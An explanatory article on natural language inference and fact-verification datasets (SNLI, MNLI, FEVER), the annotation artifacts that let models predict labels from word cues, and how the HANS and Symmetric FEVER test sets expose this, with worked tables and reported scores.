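# Symmetric FEVER, HANS and learned heuristics: how language-understanding models generalise when label cues stop working

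## The two tasks, their training sets, and what a shifted test set is

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Fact verification is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. In both tasks, the correct label depends on how the two texts relate. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly trained neural networks for these tasks on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Many of these networks score well on new pairs from the same collection but much worse on pairs where the word cues found in that collection no longer predict the label. Two test sets from 2019, Symmetric FEVER for fact verification and HANS for NLI, measure this drop.

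### What the labels mean

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In one example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators labelled the pair entailment. With the same premise, "The pitch is empty" would be a contradiction, and "The men are playing for a trophy" would be neutral, because the premise does not settle whether they are.

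The labels rest on everyday judgement, including common knowledge about the world, and require a convention for whether two sentences refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues use the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe one event and neutral if they may describe two. SNLI mostly avoids this ambiguity by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

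The standard dataset for fact verification is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), introduced in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its labels are SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" as an example of a REFUTED claim, because a Wikipedia sentence describes Rogue as a superhero in American comic books. Here too, the line between labels is partly convention. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person may hold two citizenships. A strict reader could similarly object that Rogue may appear in both American and Canadian comic books.

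A complete FEVER system retrieves Wikipedia pages, picks sentences from them, and classifies the claim against those sentences. Retrieval is itself hard. The first baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when supported and refuted verdicts also required the right evidence. Symmetric FEVER concerns only the classification step, with the evidence provided. At that step, fact verification is close to NLI. The evidence is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and the three labels of each task correspond.

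### How people wrote the training texts

The premises and the evidence are text that already existed. People wrote the hypotheses and the claims to order.

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators turned each sentence into short factual claims, then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" when negated and "Barack Obama visited France" after a similar substitution. The guidelines suggested spending up to about a minute on each altered claim. In a separate stage, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim and recorded the evidence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0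 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.68.

FEVER has 185,445 claims. Its training set is unbalanced, with 80,035 claims labelled as supported, 29,775 as refuted and 35,639 as not having enough information. The development and test sets each have equal numbers of the three labels.

SNLI has 570,152 pairs, of which 550,152 are for training. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw photo captions without the photos. For each one, they wrote a caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

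Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Its premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training.

In SNLI and MNLI, then, workers had the label before they wrote the sentence, so a worker facing the third box had to invent something false. In FEVER, the type of alteration similarly influenced the label, since negating a true claim tends to produce a refuted one. During trials, most FEVER annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this. Even after the redesign, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification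 Models* that claims containing phrases such as "did not" tended to be labelled REFUTED.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Most of the models first tested on Symmetric FEVER and HANS learned the task directly from these training sets. The best known is BERT, an encoder, which is a network that turns each word piece in a text into a vector that depends on all the pieces around it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, where it learned to predict missing word pieces and to tell whether one passage followed another. This pretraining used no NLI labels.

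Fine-tuning then adapts the encoder to the task. The two texts go in as one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between them. Let C be the final vector at the classification marker, with H entries, and let W be a new matrix with one row of H weights for each of the K labels. The model's probabilities for the labels are

p = softmax(CWᵀ),

and training lowers −log p(correct label), averaged over the training pairs. In the smaller BERT, H is 768, so three labels need only 2,304 new weights. The procedure nevertheless updates all of the encoder's 110 million parameters too. After three passes over the data, the larger BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI test pairs from the training genres. The correct label is the only feedback in this process. A right answer that comes from comparing the two texts and an equally confident right answer that comes from one word of the hypothesis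 have the same loss.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model. The user puts the task into the input text, either as an instruction alone (zero-shot) or with worked examples (few-shot, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow dataset risks making it rely on spurious features of that dataset. They expected zero-shot prompting to avoid this, except where a spurious correlation is widespread in the pretraining text.

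*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) presented each NLI item in a prompt as a multiple-choice question and took the option letter the model gave the highest probability as its label. The paper used Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy was poor on four of the five benchmarks. A single example raised it considerably, and examples beyond the third or fourth added little.

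Whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted affects what its test score can be compared with. For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, the held-out MNLI pairs come from the same source as its training data. A prompted model has had no such training, apart from the few pairs in its prompt and any part of the benchmark in its pretraining text. (Madaan and colleagues looked for score inflation from such leakage in two models they pretrained themselves, and found almost none.) The distinction is also not sharp. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes context distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on the outputs of a prompted one.

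### Two rules and twelve pairs

An in-distribution test set is drawn by the same process as the training data, usually by setting some pairs aside at random. It gives a good estimate of how a model will do on more data of the same kind, but it can fail completely to show which rule the model applies.

This example uses two rules and twelve invented pairs. The first ten pairs represent an in-distribution test, and the last two are added to it. The meaning rule outputs "entailed" when the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The overlap rule outputs "entailed" when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. "Not entailed" covers both contradiction and neutral.

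| | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse and the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. | entailed | entailed |
| 2 | The tired cook slept. | The cook slept. | entailed | entailed |
| 3 | The baker sang in the garden. | The baker sang. | entailed | entailed |
| 4 | The clerk was thanked by the farmer. | The farmer thanked the clerk. | entailed | entailed |
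| 5 | The driver opened the window and left. | The driver left. | entailed | entailed |
| 6 | The nurse laughed. | The nurse wept. | not entailed | not entailed |
| 7 | The cook slept. | The cook dreamed of Paris. | not entailed | not entailed |
| 8 | The baker sang in the garden. | The baker sang in the kitchen. | not entailed | not entailed |
| 9 | The farmer thanked the clerk. | The farmer ignored the clerk. | not entailed | not entailed |
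| 10 | The driver left. | The driver left early. | not entailed | not entailed |
| 11 | The farmer was thanked by the clerk. | The farmer thanked the clerk. | not entailed | **entailed** |
| 12 | The nurse near the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. | not entailed | **entailed** |

Both rules score 100% on pairs 1 to 10, but only the meaning rule gets pairs 11 and 12 right. The overlap rule still scores 83% over all twelve pairs, which looks like the score of a fairly good model with a few weak spots. Only its 0% score on the last two pairs reveals that it relies on overlap.

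The same holds at any size. Two rules can differ in accuracy only through the pairs on which their outputs differ, so for rules f and g

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f and g disagree),

where P is the probability under the process that produces the test. If the rules disagree on one pair in a hundred, their accuracies lie within one percentage point of each other. A larger test from the same source does not help much, since it only measures the same small difference more exactly. What helps is a different source, in which the disagreements are common.

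McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate the point with sentences about a judge and an actor. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model may get this right by using the grammar or the word overlap between the sentences. Swapping the nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the same hypothesis even though the word overlap is unchanged.

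A third rule, "entailed when the hypothesis has fewer words than the premise", also scores 100% on the first ten pairs and 0% on pairs 11 and 12. Failure on those two pairs is therefore consistent with the overlap rule but doesn't show that a model uses it.

### Three ways to shift a test

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is drawn by a different process from the training data. The generalisation gap is a model's in-distribution accuracy minus its accuracy on the OOD test. How much we can learn from a gap depends on what the test's makers changed.

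A shifted test set may change the domain. Williams and colleagues built such a test into MNLI: the training set covers five of the ten genres, and the "mismatched" half of the test set covers the other five, including face-to-face conversation and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Models scored almost as well on the new genres as on the familiar ones. ESIM, a strong model of the time, scored 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on new ones, and the larger BERT later scored 86.7% and 85.9%. These results suggest that the models can handle new vocabulary and style, but they are much weaker evidence that the models don't rely on cues. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under nearly the same instructions, so any habits they had will appear in both halves.

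Moving a model to another dataset can reduce its accuracy far more. Thorne and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it FEVER claims with the correct evidence. It scored 38.54%, while the same architecture trained on FEVER scored between 80% and 88%. But topic, length of evidence and labelling conventions changed together, so we cannot attribute the drop to any one cause.

A second method asks people to write examples that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label. The writer kept trying hypotheses until the current model misclassified one or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the target labels, and the test sets include only model errors whose labels they confirmed. The first of the three rounds used BERT, and the other two used groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor to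 BERT.

The first-round BERT scores 0% on the first-round test by design, so that figure reflects only how the examples were selected. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same SNLI and MNLI data, scored 47.6% on that test, but 25.4% and 22.1% on the two later rounds, in which writers targeted RoBERTa models. Some of the difficulty is specific to the model the writers targeted, but some is shared, since BERT also fell below the 33% chance level on the later rounds. ANLI was still hard in late 2024, when Madaan and colleagues found no model above 70% on its third round. Fact verification has a counterpart in FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition that, according to *CFEVER* (2024), began with claims written to fool systems built on FEVER.

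Writers for ANLI could use any trick that fooled the model, and no heuristic was chosen beforehand. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, therefore had to annotate the development sets by hand afterwards to find out what kinds of inference the items involve.

HANS and Symmetric FEVER reverse that order. Their creators first stated a heuristic, a decision rule that relies on a cue instead of the relation between the two texts, and then built items on which it fails. Such a set is adversarially constructed in that it targets a rule, not a particular model's weights. Researchers can therefore predict a score before running any model. HANS includes thousands of pairs like 11 and 12 above, on which a model that follows the overlap rule should score 0%. Symmetric FEVER pairs each claim once with evidence that supports it and once with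 evidence that refutes it, so a model that looks only at the claim should score exactly 50%.

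## How words in a claim or hypothesis come to predict the label

Unlike Symmetric FEVER, the FEVER, SNLI and MNLI datasets have no safeguard against models that read only one of the two texts. A classifier can often predict the label from the claim or hypothesis alone. Any accuracy above the majority baseline (the accuracy of always predicting the most common label) comes from that one text. Much of this signal comes from how people write when asked for a false sentence.

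### The habits of hurried writers

A worker who has to write something false about the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" can quickly write that the dogs are sleeping, that the animals are cats, or that nobody is in the field. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found traces of all three approaches in SNLI. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and workers probably mention cats because many of the photos show dogs.

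Workers also had habits when writing for the other two labels. For a sentence that might be true, they often added a cause or purpose that the caption leaves open, or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". For one that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar, and "some" or "at least" for an exact number. The sample sentences in SNLI's instructions follow the same patterns ("animals outdoors", "to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed the workers. That seems likely, although workers in a hurry might have found the same shortcuts without them.

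Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the rest. HANS is built around this overlap, which a hypothesis-only model cannot detect because it doesn't see the premise.

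### Hypothesis-only results on SNLI and MNLI

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with InferSent, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and condenses it into one vector.

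| Test | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

InferSent's MNLI figures are for the development set. The two classifiers score within three points of each other, so most of the signal InferSent uses is available from words and short phrases. InferSent scores only 0.3 points lower on the new genres, which fits the suspicion that the same writers brought the same habits to both halves of MNLI.

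Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. Its gains over the baseline were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which people were asked to write hypotheses. It showed no gain on a dataset about resolving pronouns. On another dataset, built by template from annotations of who did what in an event, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model given both texts (80.6%). The hypotheses in that dataset include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a reader can tell which is true without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from relying on a give-away word, since the model is using a regularity of the world, but a hypothesis-only score does not show which of the two a model is doing.

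The fact that fastText can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone does not prove that a model given both the premise and the hypothesis relies on the same cues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it had not. They then tested three strong models of the time on both parts. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the MNLI genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. FastText scores 0% on the hard part by definition, so DIIN must be using the premise a good deal to get 72.7% there. The drop suggests that it also uses the cues, though some of the hard items may be harder for other reasons.

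A different way of collecting the sentences might avoid this. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model. It scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds when given only the hypothesis, and 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% when given the premise as well. The first round still contains usable cues, and the premise hardly helped in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the later tests, because a model trained on the same ANLI pairs reached about 86% on MNLI. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several writing procedures on small new datasets. Hypothesis-only models did worse on data from the new procedures than from the standard one, but according to the paper, lower-quality data could produce the same result.

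### Claim-only results on FEVER

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on FEVER claims without evidence. BERT scored 61.7% on the development set, where guessing gives 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system in the 2018 FEVER competition, scored 69.7% with evidence, only eight points more. An older model scored 52.1% even with evidence.

Some of BERT's success might reflect knowledge from pretraining, which included Wikipedia. A model trained on text about Barack Obama may not need evidence to reject a false claim about him. To test for this, Schuster and colleagues trained another model, InferSent, twice on the claims alone. One version began with GloVe vectors, which represent each word according to the words that appear near it in a large body of web text. The other began with random vectors, which carry no information about the world. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%. The information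 in the GloVe vectors therefore added about three points, but the random version, which could learn only from the training claims, was still 21 points above the baseline. The test does not settle how much BERT's own pretraining contributed, because its further lead of 4.4 points over InferSent could come from Wikipedia facts or from a better encoder.

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa and also ran it on only the supported and refuted claims.

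| RoBERTa on FEVER | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| Supported or refuted | 79.1% | 92.2% |

The second row is more relevant to Symmetric FEVER, which has only those two labels. Guessing would score 50% with two labels. A model scores 29 points above that using the claim alone, and adding the evidence raises its score by another 13 points. A model could therefore seem reasonably competent at this task while making almost no use of the evidence.

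Thorne and Vlachos found that claims also predict labels in Liar-Plus and MultiFC, two datasets of real political and news claims. RoBERTa scored higher when given only the claim than when also given the accompanying text, slightly on MultiFC (46.0% against 44.8%) and by much more on the full label set of Liar-Plus (28.7% against 20.5%). But the accompanying text in these datasets isn't evidence in FEVER's sense, and Thorne and Vlachos attribute the cues to political viewpoints rather than annotators' shortcuts.

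### Which phrases carry the signal

An obvious way to find the cues is to rank each phrase w by p(l|w), the share of its occurrences that carry label l. This works badly, because a phrase that occurs once has a share of 100% for some label. Poliak and colleagues dropped words with fewer than five occurrences. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards the average. Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information, which needs no cut-off:

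LMI(w,l) = p(w,l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) ).

Here p(w,l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the data that are phrase w in a claim with label l, and p(l) is the share that are in claims with label l. The logarithm measures how much the phrase raises the probability of the label, and the factor in front measures how often the phrase and label occur together.

Take an invented training set with 100,000 bigrams (two-word sequences), of which 20,000 are in refuted claims, so that p(l) = 0.2. The bigram "was never" occurs 500 times, 400 of them in refuted claims. Then p(w,l) = 400/100,000 = 0.004 and p(l|w) = 400/500 = 0.8. With natural logarithms,

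LMI = 0.004 · log(0.8/0.2) = 0.004 × 1.386 ≈ 0.0055.

Two more invented bigrams show what the formula does to rare and uninformative phrases.

| Bigram | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was never | 500 | 400 | 80% | 5,545 |
| hardly swam | 2 | 2 | 100% | 32 |
| in the | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 0 |

"Hardly swam" ranks first by share alone, but "was never" has an LMI about 170 times higher. The LMI ranking suits the purpose because a cue that occurs twice can affect very few answers. High frequency alone doesn't produce a high LMI either, since "in the" scores zero because it doesn't change the probability of the label.

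In the real FEVER training set, Schuster and colleagues obtained these ten highest-ranked bigrams for the refuted label:

| Bigram | LMI in training, in millionths | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
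| incapable being | 511 | 89% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |
| not have | 352 | 78% | 92% |

Nearly all of these phrases negate a statement. ("Incapable being" is presumably "incapable of being" with the "of" dropped.) Several, such as "failed to" and "yet to", seem to come from annotators following the advice to avoid a plain "not". "To be" is so common that it ranks above "unable to", even though only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims.

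Refuted claims make up a fifth of the training set but a third of the development set, which raises the share for every bigram in the development set, so the higher shares there do not necessarily mean that the cues are stronger. After a correction for this difference, "did not" is about 19 times as frequent in refuted claims as in other claims in the training set, and about 18 times in the development set. The cue is therefore about as useful on the in-distribution test as in training.

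Cues for the other labels are weaker. The top bigrams for supported claims include "least one" and "person who", which suggests that annotators made claims vaguer, much as SNLI's workers did for entailment. For claims without enough information, three of the top ten bigrams are names such as "Wyatt Earp" that never occur in the development set, so they don't help predict its labels. Schuster and colleagues estimate that 34.3% of refuted development claims contain one of the 1,000 highest-ranked bigrams for their label, compared with 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of those without enough information.

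### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Few people would defend "cat" as a sign of contradiction, but "did not", or "amazing" in a film review, is harder to judge. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language-understanding task, because context can reverse the contribution of any word. They define a competency problem as one in which p(y|x), the probability of label y given any single feature x, is the same for all labels. A film can be "amazing" or "far from amazing", so a competent reader does not decide before reading the rest. A classifier that relies on the word may be useful for sorting reviews, but in their view it has learned how often people use the word in praise, not how sentences express praise.

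They also explain why such correlations are hard to keep out of a dataset. Imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, discards that review with probability r and draws again. Of every 100 reviews with the word, 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) negative ones survive. The positive share is then

50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

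This is 50% when r = 0 and 52.6% when r = 0.1, a slight bias. Gardner and colleagues do not think writers really work this way, but they think the result resembles what real habits produce.

Collecting more data from the same writers leaves the 52.6% where it is and makes it easier to detect. The test statistic for a departure from one half is

z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where n is the number of occurrences of the word. For a share of 52.6%, z is about 0.5 when n is 100, well within chance, and about 5.3 when n is 10,000, far outside it. More writers help only if their habits differ, and SNLI's workers all read the same instructions.

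Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version of this test to the roughly 28,000 different words in SNLI. Even with a threshold strict enough for that many tests, a very large number of words failed. Many were ordinary words with a slight lean towards one label, such as "there" and "near" for entailment and "for" and "to" for neutral. ("To" is what one would expect from all those purpose clauses.)

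These slight leanings affect models. Gardner and colleagues tested a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. Each input had a single word in one text and nothing in the other. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues point out, so the figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

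Two replies appeared in 2022. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words can predict labels in data that nobody would call biased. He works with a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", in which a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective each vary. There are three ways for a word to become informative:

- Reviewers may like pizza more than sushi, so that "pizza" predicts praise.
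- They may negate more often in one kind of review than in the other, so that "wasn't" predicts the sentiment.
- They may negate less than half the time, so that "delicious" predicts praise.

The third is hardly a bias. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and 10% of each use negation, then 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive. The rest are negative reviews with phrases like "wasn't delicious". For every word to be uninformative, reviewers would have to negate exactly half of their sentences in both positive and negative reviews, and have no preference between the dishes. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that real data will almost never meet them all.

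He proposes asking what happens to the label when someone changes the word. If "pizza" becomes "sushi", the sentiment stays the same, so the correlation with "pizza" is spurious and will probably fail among reviewers with other tastes. If "delicious" becomes "disappointing", the sentiment flips, so the word has a real effect on the label, and its correlation fails only where the word's meaning or the use of negation changes. Word counts cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to judge which is which.

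This criterion is awkward for FEVER because removing a negation can change the label. Without "never", the refuted claim "Obama has never been to the UK before" becomes a supported one, so negation resembles "delicious" more than "pizza". Eisenstein makes the same point about his own grammar, where neither criterion gives a reason to single out negation. The effect of "did not" depends on the claim around it, since negation makes a true statement false and a false one true. FEVER's annotators mostly started from true statements, so the 83% reflects that starting point and could easily change with another set of writers.

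Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, share the concern about single words but doubt that balancing can solve the problem. They give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four bigrams, and it will then probably call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance the bigrams, then longer sequences, but a model can learn nothing from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

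Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balance is undesirable. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, and readers fill it in with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model without these defaults would lack knowledge that human readers use constantly. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly pointed out that deleting the easy examples from SNLI would discard real inferences, such as the link between "dog" and "animal", and that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make "no" a cue for the other two labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

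Defaults are harder to justify in fact verification, where the evidence is supposed to override them. Schuster and colleagues use the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019 and false afterwards. A model that relies on what it learned in training will misjudge the claim either before or after that date, whatever evidence it is given.

In tasks with two texts, the label is meant to depend on the relation between them, so balancing can stop once neither text predicts the label on its own. Symmetric FEVER balances whole claims, which removes cues from phrases such as "very good" as well as single words such as "good". It is a small test set, however, and Schuster and colleagues judged that a symmetric training set of useful size would be too expensive to write.

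### A cue in the evidence

Claim-only tests cannot detect label cues in the evidence. In FEVER, supported and refuted claims come with the sentences that settle them, but claims without enough information have no such sentences. Whoever trains a classifier must decide what to use as evidence for those claims, and that choice could easily introduce a cue.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how much the choice of evidence for the NOT ENOUGH INFO class matters. They worked mainly with SciFact, a collection of expert-written scientific claims that a system checks against research abstracts. They kept the claims and labels comparable and varied only that evidence. One version used a fixed placeholder, and another used an unrelated passage. Of two harder versions, one used passages that share many words with the claim but do not settle it, and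 the other used passages from a paper cited for the claim, but not the decisive ones.

DeBERTa, an encoder of the same family as BERT, learned the placeholder version perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.000 for NOT ENOUGH INFO on a test with placeholders. F1 combines how many such cases a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. On both harder versions the score was 0.000, because the model never gave the label. It assigned nearly every case to supported or refuted with high confidence. The same happened in all five training runs and with two other encoders.

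A model can recognise placeholder evidence by its length, because it averages two words while the harder passages run to more than 200. Unrelated passages are long enough to avoid this cue, but they share few words with the claim, so a model can learn to detect a change of topic. On 54 hard cases that two people had checked by hand, models trained on unrelated passages found only 21.6% of the cases with insufficient evidence. Training on passages with high word overlap raised this to 69.1%, and training on a balanced mixture of all the versions raised it to 91.5%. With 54 cases, only large differences like these are reliable. The harder passages also differ from one another in length and overlap, and may carry cues of their own.

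Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-following language model, mostly managed without the shortcut until it learned it from fine-tuning data. When Qiu and colleagues prompted the model without examples, it found 96.3% of the hard cases, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45% of the items in the wider test when the correct share was about 35%. After fine-tuning on placeholders, it found 1.1% of the hard cases. After fine-tuning on the balanced mixture, it found 85.6% and used the label at about the correct rate.

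Qiu and colleagues checked only a subset of FEVER, without human review of the hard cases, and saw the same fall from 1.000 to 0.000. Thorne and Vlachos filled in the missing evidence with random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to each claim, a fairly sensible choice. Adding evidence then raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 27 points with three labels but only 13 with two. Some of the larger gain may come from recognising the filler sentences, which affects how to read the full-input scores above.

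## Symmetric FEVER: the same claim under both labels

Symmetric FEVER keeps the cues in the claims but stops them from predicting the label. Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and new evidence by hand so that every claim appears under both labels. For example, the phrase "did not" occurs equally often under each label.

### From one pair to four

One example from Schuster and colleagues starts with a FEVER pair about the basketball player Magic Johnson. The claim is that he did not play for the Lakers. The evidence refutes it, because he played for them for 13 seasons. An annotator then writes one new claim and one new piece of evidence under these conditions:

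- The new evidence has to reverse the label of the original claim. Here it must support the claim that Johnson did not play for the Lakers, so in the invented version he played only for the Giants.
- The original evidence has to give the new claim the reverse label too. Here it must support the new claim, which is that Johnson played for the Lakers.
- The new claim and the new evidence, put together, must have the same label as the original pair. They do, since a man who played only for the Giants did not play for the Lakers.

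Pairing the original claim with the new evidence, and the new claim with the original evidence, completes the set of four. The last column of the table shows the label given by a rule based only on the claim, which is "refuted" if the claim contains "did not" and "supported" otherwise.

| Pair | Evidence | Claim | Correct label | "Did not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | refuted | refuted |
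| Written | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | refuted | **supported** |
| Crossed, old claim | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | supported | **refuted** |
| Crossed, new claim | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | supported | supported |

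The rule gets two pairs right and two wrong. No other word or phrase would do better. Suppose a phrase w occurs n times in the original claim and m times in the new one. Each claim appears once under each label, so w occurs n + m times in supported pairs and n + m times in refuted pairs, and

p(l|w) = (n + m) / (2(n + m)) = 0.5

for both labels. The same count works for phrases in the evidence, since each evidence text also appears once under each label. It works for the test set as a whole too, because adding up balanced sets gives a balanced total. The LMI score of every phrase is therefore zero.

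Knowing about basketball does not help either, because a model that remembers Johnson's career and ignores the evidence gets both claims right with the real evidence and both wrong with the invented evidence.

### The 956 pairs

Schuster and colleagues started from 239 FEVER pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, and expanded them to 956, with 478 under each label. They drew the originals at random from those that NSMN, a leading system, had labelled correctly. They wanted to measure how far accuracy falls on the new pairs, so they avoided starting from pairs that NSMN already found hard. This choice may have favoured claims whose cues point to the correct label, since NSMN would have got more of those right if it relied on cues.

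To check the result, two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs. They could also answer that the evidence was not enough. Their answers agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Chance agreement is 50% with two equally common labels, so

κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

They reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of cases. A model that judged the pairs as well as these two people would score about 94%.

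### The first scores, and which pairs they cover

Schuster and colleagues tested three models trained on FEVER. The FEVER column below covers only the supported and refuted pairs of the development set, so the correct label in both tests is always one of those two.

| Model | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER, generated pairs | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 points |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 points |
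| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 points |

BERT leads NSMN by more than four points on FEVER but has no lead on the generated pairs. Unfamiliar words cannot explain the drop, because every word in those pairs also occurs in FEVER.

It is less clear which pairs the 2019 scores cover. Schuster and colleagues give 58.7% as NSMN's accuracy "on the symmetric test set", which has 956 pairs, but their caption for the results table describes the same figure as accuracy on the "generated" pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, "generated" refers only to the 239 written pairs. It could also mean all three new pairs in each set, 717 in total.

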